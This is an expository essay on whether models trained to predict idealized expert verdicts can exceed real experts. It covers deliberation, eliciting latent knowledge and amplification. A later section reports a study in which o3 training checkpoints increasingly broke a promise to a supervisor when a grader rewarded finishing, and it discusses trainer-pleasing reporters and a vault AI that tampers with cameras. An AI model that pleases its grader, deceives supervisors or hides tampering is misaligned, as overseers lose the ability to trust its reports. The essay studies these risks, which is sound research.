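# Whether predicting the verdicts of idealized experts can yield better answers than the real experts give

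## What is predicted, and what it means to exceed the panel

Most machine learning depends on questions whose answers somebody can look up or test. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a mathematician can check a proof. Nobody can check the answers to some other questions in this way, such as whether a comatose patient would have woken if treatment had continued, or how much an objection damages a moral theory. Experts give conflicting answers to such questions. One proposal is to train an AI model in these fields by having it predict what the experts would say if they knew more, thought for longer or discussed the matter properly.

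The *panel* is the group of experts whose judgments supply the training data. A *verdict* is an answer to one question, from one expert or from the panel as a whole, and it may be a choice or a probability. The *idealized verdict* is what the panel would answer with more information, more time or better discussion. A *predictor* is a model that predicts idealized verdicts without anyone doing the work that would produce them. An accurate predictor would give people answers in seconds that would otherwise take long deliberation. But the model learns from the panel's own verdicts, so it is unclear whether it can be right where the panel is wrong.

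### Why train on verdicts that nobody has given

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions "conceptual" if they have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can still make progress on them by arguing. Its main examples are ethics and consciousness.

Medicine has such questions too. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had limited life-sustaining treatment or another fatal complication had intervened, so nobody will ever observe whether the patient would have recovered. Three to five clinicians reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery under continued treatment. Shen and colleagues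 warn that a model trained on labels that count all these patients as unable to recover largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment.

So expert verdicts have to stand in for the missing answer key, and careful verdicts do this better than hasty ones. But careful verdicts take time. According to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that worked on automating deliberation, a single well-researched judgment can take up to five hours. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short criticism of one short argument. To get reliable labels for the teaching strategies in tutoring transcripts, two experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) met weekly for six months to argue over cases and revise their labelling rules. Experts can't do this for a million questions, so the hope is that they can do it for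 a few hundred and a model can supply the rest.

### The procedure

"What the experts would say on reflection" has no definite meaning until someone fixes how much time they get, which information they may consult and how they talk to one another. These choices define the *idealized process*. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one in *implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question as a computer file, spends a few days on it with every normal tool, including programming, experiments and conversation with friends, and then writes an answer. The person may also put sub-questions to a prediction of their own considered judgment. A different process would define a different target for prediction. Christiano worries about cases like a four-year-old who reflects on political economy and ends up no wiser. An idealized process improves on its participants only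 if they know how to use the time and resources it gives them.

Next, people actually run the process on a small share of the questions. In Christiano's scheme, the machine asks for human help 1% of the time and predicts the human's answer the other 99%. The sampled questions have to resemble the ones people will later care about, because a predictor could score almost perfectly on arbitrary questions, most of them meaningless, and still fail on every one that mattered.

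Then comes the training. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, gave this step a precise form. They write *h(q, u, t)* for the probability that person *u* assigns to question *q* at time *t*, where *t* is fast, medium or slow. The training data hold many fast judgments and few slow ones. The model must predict slow judgments that the researchers have held back, and its loss is the average squared gap between prediction and judgment. Fast judgments earn their place because they cost so little and because on very easy or very hard questions they barely differ from slow ones. (Their own dataset proved too noisy to be a good test of the idea.)

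The last step is to apply the predictor to questions on which nobody ran the process. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up to the work of Cooper and colleagues, describes a small version of this train-and-apply sequence, in which an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, learned from a few hundred expert ratings of philosophical and other conceptual critiques. In the longest training run, its ranking error on critiques it had not seen fell from 0.111 to 0.053. This error counts the pairs put in the wrong order, weighting each by the gap between the experts' ratings. Most of those ratings came from one careful person rather than a long group deliberation, so the result is stronger evidence about training and applying a predictor than about predicting the verdicts of idealized experts.

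A low error of this kind shows that the predictions agree with the process, but they may still be false. The predictor can misjudge what the idealized panel would say, and the idealized panel can be mistaken. Comparing predictions with a held-out set of deliberated verdicts can reveal only the first kind of mistake.

### More information, more time, better discussion

An idealized process can improve on the panel's present verdicts in three ways, and they repair different defects.

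One way to idealize experts is to give them more information. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), doctors graded photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. One of the conditions was macular edema, a swelling that generally requires stereoscopic images or a cross-sectional scan of the retina to diagnose properly. The graders had only flat photographs, so they used fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a proxy. Predicting the idealized verdict would mean predicting, from the photograph, what the same doctors would conclude if they had the scan.

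More time can help experts make better use of evidence they already have. Emery Cooper, the main rater in the dataset of arguments, rechecked most of her ratings of 52 test critiques before seeing other people's. Her average distance from the group's eventual average rating fell from 0.123 to 0.077 on the project's error scale. She could consult AI models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they added little to the benefit of rechecking itself. The group average includes her final ratings, which may explain some of the convergence.

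Discussion brings out what one person saw and another missed. In the retina study, three specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed their disagreements face to face until they reached a consensus. Alone, they had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus rated as moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% emerged only through discussion. Because these figures use the consensus as the standard, they cannot establish that the consensus was right. Some corrections did have a plain physical basis, though, because graders had mistaken specks of dust on the lens for lesions.

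Researchers can sometimes measure these effects separately. A deliberative poll surveys a representative group of citizens, gives them briefing material and time to talk, and surveys them again to learn what the public would think if it considered an issue more deeply. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports the stages of one such poll, on whether to resume a construction project. Support rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the participants received information, and was 59.2% after they discussed it. *DeliberationBench* (2026), however, cites research in which average opinion often shifted substantially between the first survey and the last.

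### Better than which expert

The economist Tom Cunningham distinguished four standards for being "better than the experts" in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), an essay on models that learn by imitation. Each standard compares the model's average squared error with a different human error. The weak standard uses the average of the individual experts' errors. Under the medium standard, the model has to match the error of the experts' average answer. The strong standard uses the error of the expert with the best overall record. The super-strong standard uses the error of whichever expert came closest on each question, though no real panel could identify that expert without already knowing the answer.

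To illustrate the differences, suppose a panel faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On 80 ordinary ones, each expert is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. On another 12, every expert makes the same mistake, which fuller information would correct. On the last 8, they also all make the same mistake, but no information or deliberation available to them would correct it. A mistake that most or all of the panel make together is a *shared error*, and pooling their answers cannot remove it.

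A single expert scores 70, answering 87.5% of the 80 ordinary questions correctly and none of the other 20. A majority vote does better because independent errors tend to cancel out. Three experts average 76.6, five average 78.7, and a very large panel approaches 80 but can't exceed it.

In the table, *a* is the correct answer, *hᵢ* is expert *i*'s answer, and E is the average over all questions. The scores use the share of right answers instead of squared error, and a majority vote instead of the average answer.

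| Standard | The model must at least match | Human error in symbols | Score of a panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average expert | mean over *i* of E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 70 |
| Medium | the pooled panel | E[(*a* − mean of *hᵢ*)²] | 78.7 |
| Strong | the best expert overall | minimum over *i* of E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | 70 |
| Super-strong | the best expert on each question | E[minimum over *i* of (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] | just under 80 |

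All five experts here are equally able, so the best expert overall scores no higher than the average one, and any lead would be luck. That makes the strong standard easier to meet than the medium one. The order reverses on other panels. If one specialist is right 95% of the time and four colleagues toss coins, a majority vote of the five is right only about 67% of the time, so the specialist is much harder to match than the pool. Cunningham therefore notes that neither standard is harder in general.

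Suppose a predictor scores 75, beating both the average expert and the best expert but losing to a vote of five experts. Whether it outperforms human experts depends on which of these standards is used. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily pass every standard except the super-strong one by averaging out noise and combining specialists, but that the super-strong standard requires something more.

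The demanding version of the question is whether a predictor can exceed the *capability ceiling*, the accuracy of the best verdicts the panel gives today, whether from its best member or from pooling. In the example, the ceiling is 80 for a large panel. A predictor can exceed it only by correctly answering some of the 20 questions that every expert gets wrong. Better-informed experts would get 12 of these right, so a flawless prediction of their verdicts would score 92 and repeat their mistakes on the other 8.

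Cunningham points out that many benchmarks use human labels as the truth. Even a real gain could therefore go unnoticed. If testers marked the 100 questions against the panel's present verdicts, a predictor that got all 12 correctable questions right would lose 12 points for those answers.

### Finding an answer and verifying one

That problem would disappear if people could check each answer directly. For some questions they can, even when they would have little hope of finding the answer themselves. The standard example is factoring. Cryptographers have published a series of very large numbers, each the product of two primes, and challenged others to find the primes. Factoring the 250-digit number took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 Stephen Weis, working with Anthropic's model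 Claude, factored a 270-digit number from the series. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes.

Anyone can now check the factors by multiplying them, which a computer does instantly. The last three digits alone give a partial test. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and the challenge number ends in 391. Readers don't need to trust Weis or Claude or understand the method, because a wrong pair of factors would give a wrong product. *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number, the size that protects much of today's encrypted traffic, would take roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring the 260-digit challenge number, but checking its factors would still be trivial.

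To *verify* an answer here means putting it through a check that would expose it if it were wrong. Finding it convincing is not enough. Cooper and colleagues give a small example. An argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, one of which is that a certain aunt believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic replies that this premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the reply's worth at 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9, with a fluent and orderly justification that could easily have persuaded a hurried reader.

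Predicted verdicts differ widely in how well anyone can check them. If the predicted verdict is that a patient's retina is swollen, a doctor can check it with a scan. No test can check the predicted chance of recovery for any of the 1,429 cardiac patients. At most, someone could compare it with what more clinicians, or the same ones after longer thought, would have estimated.

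## The view that the limit is what the idealized process could reach and people could verify

Where nobody can check an answer, as with the cardiac patients, it is tempting to say that a model can't improve on the experts. One view turns this thought into a general limit on predicted verdicts. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A perfect predictor outputs the idealized verdict and nothing better.
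2. The idealized verdict beats the panel's present verdict only where the idealized process would find the right answer and the panel has not.
3. People can train a model to give these better verdicts, and test whether it does, only where they could eventually verify the result.

The argument is meant to show that predicted verdicts can be better than the real experts' answers only on questions that the idealized process would get right and whose answers people could verify.

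Premises 1 and 2 are about what is true, specifically how often the predictor's answers are right, whether or not anyone looks at them. Premise 3 is about what people can know and what they can train a model to do. The argument's weak point is that its conclusion reads like a claim about what is true, although one of the conclusion's two conditions comes from premise 3.

### Why a perfect predictor stops at 92

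Premise 1 is nearly a definition. A model that predicted every move of a chess champion, including the blunders, would play exactly as well as the champion and would lose to any program that beats the champion. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a flawless predictor of the idealized panel's verdicts scores 92 because it repeats the panel's mistakes on the other 8. If it gave the right answer to one of those 8, testers who compared it with the panel's verdicts would count that answer as an error.

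The premise needs one refinement, because a deliberation may not end the same way every time. Suppose three runs of the same process would put the probability of a true claim at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, or about 0.117 on average. A model that minimizes squared error learns to predict the mean, 0.7, whose error is only 0.09. In general, for a verdict *V* and a correct answer *a*,

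E[(*a* − *V*)²] = (*a* − E[*V*])² + Var(*V*),

and predicting the mean removes the last term, the variance between runs. So a predictor can beat a typical run of the process. It can't beat the average of many runs, which is the better reading of "idealized verdict" in premise 1.

Premise 1 also covers only perfect predictors, while real ones may miss the target in ways that happen to be improvements. For example, strong models sometimes don't copy the mistakes of their weaker teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

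Premise 2 follows almost by arithmetic, but it leaves out the possibility that deliberation can also lead a panel to abandon a correct answer. The example assumes that this never happens on the 80 ordinary questions. If it happened on *k* of them, the idealized panel would score 92 − *k*, and at *k* = 12 it would do no better than a large panel's vote does today.

### Predicting someone can take more than being them

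Premise 1 limits what a predictor outputs, but not what it has to work out to produce that output. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. GPTs are language models trained to predict the next piece of text. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list could easily do so by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right has to factor each number to predict the primes that follow.

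Similarly, someone who could foresee exactly which mistakes a colleague will make would be less error-prone than the colleague. Suppose the graders in the retina study recognize dust on the lens in some photographs but take it for lesions in others. A model that can tell dust from lesions has an advantage in predicting when the graders will make this mistake, but training would still push it to output "lesion" whenever they would.

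Yudkowsky's argument shows that the prediction task has no ceiling at human level, but not how much a particular model has learned from the task. In one reply to the post, a rock-paper-scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a model can win a third of its games without learning anything about the encryption. Another reply pointed out that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the reasoning that produced it. A model that did this would reproduce a shared error without learning the right answer.

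One way to look for the difference is to have a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then have it predict how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from repeating useful human steps, which the panel could in principle take too. If the direct forecast is better, the model has probably picked up something that people haven't put into words. According to the reply that proposed this comparison, each method would probably do better in some respects.

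### Accessible and inaccessible information

Suppose a predictor knows something that the panel doesn't, meaning only that its internal calculations contain the information and use it to make predictions. Whether anyone can get that information out depends on whether it is accessible, a distinction Christiano drew in 2020. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes inaccessible information as roughly anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. To predict well, the model may build up a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Listening to what Alice says next is enough to check the prediction, but not to check a claim about her thoughts.

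Christiano described two ways information can become accessible. In the first, people test a claim directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information. Randomized experiments extend this to some claims about what would happen under different conditions, but only if someone can create those conditions, which is impossible for a patient who has already died. The requirement is otherwise weak, because it is enough that people can test a claim once during training.

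The other route is transfer, in which a model that people trained on checkable questions may also answer related, uncheckable questions correctly. If the simplest way to forecast the next minute, hour and day is to run an accurate simulation, the same simulation may also forecast the next month. Christiano was unsure how far to trust this. Alice's thoughts are an even harder case, because a model can use them to predict her speech without describing them, and describing them takes extra machinery. Information is accessible if people can reach it by applying these two routes repeatedly, and inaccessible otherwise.

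Transfer is a problem for premise 3, which treats training and testing alike. A model can transfer correctly to questions that nobody can check, so training can produce good verdicts that no test could confirm. Critics have objected that this is a poor form of access, because correct and incorrect transfer look the same from the outside. Without an independent reason to expect correct transfer, people have no reason to believe the model's verdicts.

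Premise 3 also has a simpler problem. To train a predictor of idealized verdicts, people need examples of those verdicts, which they can get by running the process without knowing whether the verdicts are right. Clinicians can spend a week on one of the cardiac cases instead of a few minutes, and their revised estimate can serve as training data although nobody will ever learn the outcome. People need verification only to tell whether the revised estimate was an improvement.

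### The policy of pleasing the trainer

Christiano worried about one form of incorrect transfer in particular. Suppose people want the model to explain what Alice is thinking. They can't check its explanations, so they reward it for ones that are consistent and plausible. Training could produce a model that translates its picture of Alice's thoughts into words, but it could also produce one that predicts which answer would please its trainer and gives that instead.

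The replacement is likely to be simpler, because the trainer's reaction is observable and the model already performs prediction tasks of this kind, whereas translation needs new machinery. Replacing the question also doesn't reduce the model's reward in training. The true answer pleases the trainer most when the trainer can check it, but otherwise the trainer rewards whatever looks best, and the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day, and today is one of those days. The false explanation that he refuses it on cold days, and today is cold, sounds more natural and could easily earn more reward.

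If people act on answers of this kind, they damage whatever they cannot check. Christiano compared the result to a company that makes every decision by quick tests on things it can easily measure, which would erode everything else, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its own code.

A model that predicts idealized verdicts answers a substitute question by design. When people ask it whether a retina is swollen, they want it to predict what the panel would conclude after proper deliberation. This is much safer than ordinary trainer-pleasing because the model aims at a careful verdict instead of the trainer's first impression. But it is still predicting somebody's judgment, so if the panel would be wrong even after deliberating, the best prediction will be wrong too.

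### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the problem through a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers complicated sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But if the AI predicts the video correctly because it has taken the tampering into account, it knows about the tampering in the sense above.

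To get at this knowledge, people add a second output to the model, called the reporter. It draws on the same internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the AI's own model of the world and puts the result into human terms. If that model records what is at every point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the room.
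- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

When a thief fools the camera completely, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Both reporters fit the training labels equally well unless some labels are mistaken, in which case the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistakes. This matters a great deal for training on a panel's present verdicts. In the example, the panel's majority verdicts would be wrong on at least 20 of the 100 questions, and a direct translator that knew every answer would be marked wrong on all of those.

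The obvious remedy is better labels. Christiano and colleagues considered several rounds of improvements, each of which rules out one simulator but leaves room for a better-informed one. Suppose that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and a trusted person secretly exploits number 9 and then labels the case. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer fails, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 succeeds. Next, suppose that AI assistants teach people new science, which allows them to stage and label even subtler thefts. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that those assistants could produce.

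This last reporter in effect predicts idealized verdicts. Christiano and colleagues count it as a failure because it would miss a theft that relied on a fact beyond even the improved human understanding. They think such gaps are plausible, since training a large network can find predictive patterns with fewer resources than any process that also explains them. For example, training a future model to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. Christiano has also judged that amplification will eventually encounter inaccessible knowledge of this kind. Compared with the panel, though, the same reporter is a large success. It corrects 12 shared errors and differs from a direct translator that knows everything only on the remaining 8.

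An idealized process that gave the panel the AI's knowledge would have a much higher limit. In another example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, which no human has any concept of. A person who saw only the symptoms would say that Alice is sick, while a person with the AI's model of the world would say "nanobots". But nobody could run the idealized process to collect labels without first getting the knowledge out of the AI, which is the problem the process was meant to solve.

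### What training can and cannot rule out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about the choice between these reporters. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer. An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. The evaluator can be a person, a panel or a program.

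According to one theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn their pattern, then every model that performs as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. A model trained optimally on a panel's labels would therefore reproduce any predictable errors the panelists share. Deliberation reduces the number of errors, but the theorem still applies to those that remain. Real training is never optimal in this sense, which is why weak-to-strong generalization can happen.

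The other theorem assumes that feedback is perfect throughout training and that the evaluator would go wrong only on some questions outside it. If the training method doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models, it may still produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect a model's internal workings or favour one kind of model over another. Christiano and colleagues had already considered some such preferences. They suggested penalizing reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's reasoning seems to take more of it than looking up a fact. They then found a counterexample, in which the AI's model of the world is so large that looking up the fact is slower. Christiano at the time gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

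Whether a simulator's answer is dishonest depends on the question. "The diamond is safe" may be a false answer to "Is the diamond there?" and an accurate answer to "What would a careful observer conclude?" When the panel would have been wrong, a prediction of its verdict deceives people who take it for all the information the model has, but not people who read it as a forecast of the panel.

### Evidence from trained models

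Trainer-pleasing was mostly a theoretical worry when Christiano described it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for something like it in OpenAI's model o3. They used versions saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This run included no safety training.

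When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore had to set up a case where the grader and the developers wanted different things. They made two copies of the same version of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

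| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The grader's influence on harmless choices of coding style also tended to grow during training, while the model's behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

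Højmark and colleagues caution that this was a single training run and that most of their tasks were short programming problems. Developers could also train a predictor of verdicts without reinforcement learning, by comparing its predictions directly with recorded verdicts. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss the trainer-pleasing policy as merely hypothetical. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for matching a panel, the model could become more sensitive to what the panel wants to hear, and nobody would see any difference on questions that the panel gets right.

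Perhaps people can use this sensitivity by describing a better evaluator than the one they have. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* with a small model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing anyway. A label indicated how generously the evaluator rewarded agreement. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for a strict evaluator who gives no points for false agreement. Its accuracy averaged 73.8% across nine training runs, against 51.5% for a model trained without labels. In six of the runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed close to where it started.

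This is encouraging for training, but it doesn't cover the hard case. Whenever the reward for agreeing was below 1 point, pointing out the mistake already earned more reward, so the training data did reward right answers some of the time. In a second experiment, the training data never did. Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. With labels, 64.8% of responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without them. However, the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered part of an ability it already had. The researchers could also judge the results in both experiments, so neither shows that a model will report something its evaluators could never recognize as right.

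### Right answers that nobody can verify

An answer can be right before anyone verifies it. Astronomers worked out where Neptune must be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle used a telescope to find the planet about one degree from its calculated position. The calculation was just as accurate the day before, and would have been even if nobody had ever built the telescope. Friedl and colleagues use the case to show how a fact can be hidden from one observer and visible to another.

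No future instrument will reveal the cardiac patients' real chances of recovery. If a model gives one patient a 5% chance and another 60%, those figures can still be close to the real chances or far from them. Anti-realists would disagree, because they tie truth to what people could in principle verify, or to what ideal inquirers would eventually agree on. The second idea has defenders in ethics. On that view, either the 8 unreachable questions have no right answer or the process wasn't ideal enough. The argument could then keep the word "only" in its conclusion, but the truth would depend on a perfect inquiry that no one can carry out, and a panel that deliberates for a few days could still get it wrong.

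So the conclusion is false as a claim about accuracy. Premises 1 and 2 limit a perfect predictor to 92 right answers, and those can include answers that nobody will ever confirm. The need for verification instead limits how much of the improvement people can demonstrate.

Suppose that people could eventually verify the answers to 7 of the 12 correctable questions but never the other 5. Deliberation reverses a large panel's current answer on all 12, and checks confirm that 7 of the reversals were corrections. The example stipulates that the other 5 were corrections too, for a total gain of 12, but people who see only the verdicts don't know that. These are yes-or-no questions, so if today's panel was right about those 5, deliberation made the answers wrong and the net gain is 7 − 5 = 2. Comparing the predictor with more deliberated verdicts won't help, because a perfect predictor matches them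 in either case. Direct checks therefore show only that the true gain on these 12 questions is between 2 and 12.

The 7 confirmed corrections are some evidence that deliberation works on the other 5. The strength of that evidence depends on why those 7 were checkable. With a swollen retina, the scan that verifies the answer also provides the information that would have corrected the panel. Deliberation may have less information to draw on when no scan or later event can settle the question.

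## The view that amplified deliberation raises the limit far above the panel

The idealized panel's score of 92 depends on how much deliberation the process includes. If the experts could hand parts of a question to thousands of people as careful as themselves, they might correct some of the 8 mistakes that remain after an ordinary deliberation. *Amplification* strengthens a judge in this way, letting it consult many copies or predictions of itself on sub-questions. Christiano has argued that people's amplified judgment could be far better than anything they produce today, and that a model could learn to predict it.

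### Considered judgment as a fixed point

Christiano formalized his idea of considered judgment. Let *J* be a function that returns an answer to any question, and let *R*[*Q*, *J*] be the answer a person gives to question *Q* after a few days' work, with *J* to consult. Repeating this for every question produces a new function, *R*[*J*]. It should be at least as good as *J*, since the person can repeat *J*'s answer when they have nothing to add.

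*J* is the person's considered judgment if another round of this work would change none of the answers:

*J* = *R*[*J*]

Mathematicians call such a *J* a fixed point of *R*. Having *J* on both sides makes the definition no more circular than the equation *x* = *x*/2 + 1, whose solution is 2. Starting from 0 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches 2. Similarly, people could start with a *J* whose answers are no better than guesses and improve it round by round. Christiano used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one fixed point exists if *J* may choose its answers partly at random. The theorem doesn't show that there is only one fixed point, or that a fixed point's answers are any good.

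### Perfect chess from someone who can't plan ahead

A person who knows the rules of chess and recognizes checkmate, but can't plan ahead, might want to know whether White can force a win. On White's turn, they list White's legal moves and ask *J* about each resulting position. The answer is yes if White can force a win from at least one of them. On Black's turn, White must be able to force a win after every move Black could make.

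Suppose White can force checkmate in two moves, and each position offers about 30 legal moves. The person asks *J* about the 30 positions White can move to. Whoever handles the position after White's best move asks about the 30 positions Black can move to. Whoever handles each of those asks about 30 more, at least one of which is checkmate. Anyone can recognize checkmate, so the answer "White wins" passes back to the first person. Nobody has looked more than one move ahead. If everyone asks about every move, the search takes 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 questions.

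Longer wins work the same way. If *J* is right about every position one move later, *R*[*J*] is right about the present one. By induction, the person's considered judgment is perfect for any position from which the game must eventually end, so even a weak player can play perfectly without having learned any strategy. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to ask all the questions, so a predictor would have to learn the answers from a tiny sample.

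Christiano thinks much of this also applies to messier questions. A person who can reliably tell which of two plans is better could find the best plan by going through every possible one, and could search for its flaws in the same way. They could also ask *J* which method to use. Christiano expected considered judgment to produce physical theories as good as those of contemporary physics. But messy questions have no clear test of success like checkmate, and he noted that a search through every possible answer may turn up one that is very persuasive but wrong.

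### People consulting copies of themselves

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, turned the equation into an arrangement of people. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, he consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that contains itself, like the arrangement.

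HCH produces an answer only if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. Readers of the post asked how it could work, because if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, so will every copy. But if he can't prove a conjecture, he might notice that he could prove it from three lemmas, and ask HCH for a proof of each. The copy who receives a lemma may ask for three simpler ones, and so on until some copy can write down a proof without asking for help.

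One reader asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels of people who each work for one day and ask ten questions. A single answer would require 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ working days, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that people who knew no calculus could get roughly as far as general relativity this way, if they could pass one another references to large documents without reading them in full. He added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

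Nobody can build HCH, so a predictor has to approximate it, either by predicting what the whole of HCH would say or by predicting what one person would say after consulting the predictor itself. Christiano calls the second arrangement HCHᴾ, where P is the predictor. HCHᴾ is easier to build because each training example needs only one person and the current model. But HCHᴾ can never be more capable than P, and Christiano doubted that it would even match P. A weak model therefore limits the answers of HCHᴾ, however wise the people are.

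### The loop of amplification and distillation

Christiano's practical version starts with a weak question-answering system, *A*, and a person who has perhaps twenty seconds to use it. In one example, *A* cannot answer whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. The person asks *A* how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and *A* together form an amplified system, *A*⁺, which can answer a question that *A* alone could not.

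*A*⁺ is slow because it needs a person for every question. *Distillation* trains a fast model to reproduce the output of a slow or amplified process. The fast model then replaces *A*, people use it to answer harder questions, and the loop starts again. After ten rounds the model approximates ten levels of HCH, but each training example takes one person one day instead of a billion days. If a round takes 1,000 examples, all ten rounds take 10,000 working days.

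In each round, people produce the training answers with the previous model's help. That model's errors can therefore pass into the next one, and no step in the loop checks the answers against the truth.

### What amplification can and can't reach

To study how far the loop can go, Christiano defined what it means for one way of answering questions to be reachable from another. He calls a way of answering a policy, and writes *A* ⪰ *C* if people would be at least as happy with policy *A* as with policy *C* in any situation likely to arise in practice. A policy *C* is *reachable* from *A* if either of these holds:

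- *A*⁺ ⪰ *C*, so that one round of amplification is enough.
- Some intermediate policy *B* is reachable from *A*, and *C* is reachable from *B*.

Ideally, amplification could reach every policy by starting from one that never answers anything. An *obstruction* is a division of all policies into a weaker group and a stronger group such that amplification can't make any member of the weaker group as good as any member of the stronger one. If amplification can't reach some policy, an obstruction must exist.

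Christiano's example of an obstruction is a person whose brain holds a random yes or no for every possible string of 0s and 1s. The only way to learn one of these values is to recite the string to the person, one digit per second, and hear the reply. If the amplification procedure lasts 1,000 seconds, nobody can learn the value for a string of 2,000 digits. The values for shorter strings give no clue because all the values are random, and extra copies of the person don't help because each has the same 1,000 seconds.

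He also described a more natural case, in which people who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for only one day, have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who still write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem and offered no solution.

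The idealized panel still gets 8 questions wrong. The dispute is whether something prevents it from reaching the right answers or whether it simply hasn't deliberated enough.

### The threshold that adults may have passed

Christiano's optimism rests on a difference between adults and small children. A four-year-old plays terrible chess, and would still play terribly if they could consult their own considered judgment, because they wouldn't think to go through the moves systematically. An adult probably would think to do this, and would then play perfectly. Adults also know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can use the answer within a few days. Christiano calls this property universality. If adults have it, more deliberation keeps helping them, and the limit on their considered judgment could be very high.

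Computer science has a well-established property of the same name. A very simple machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* applies this to workers who have 15 minutes each. Together, they can compute anything a computer can if they can delegate sub-tasks and pass references to data, because each worker only has to do one step and pass on the result.

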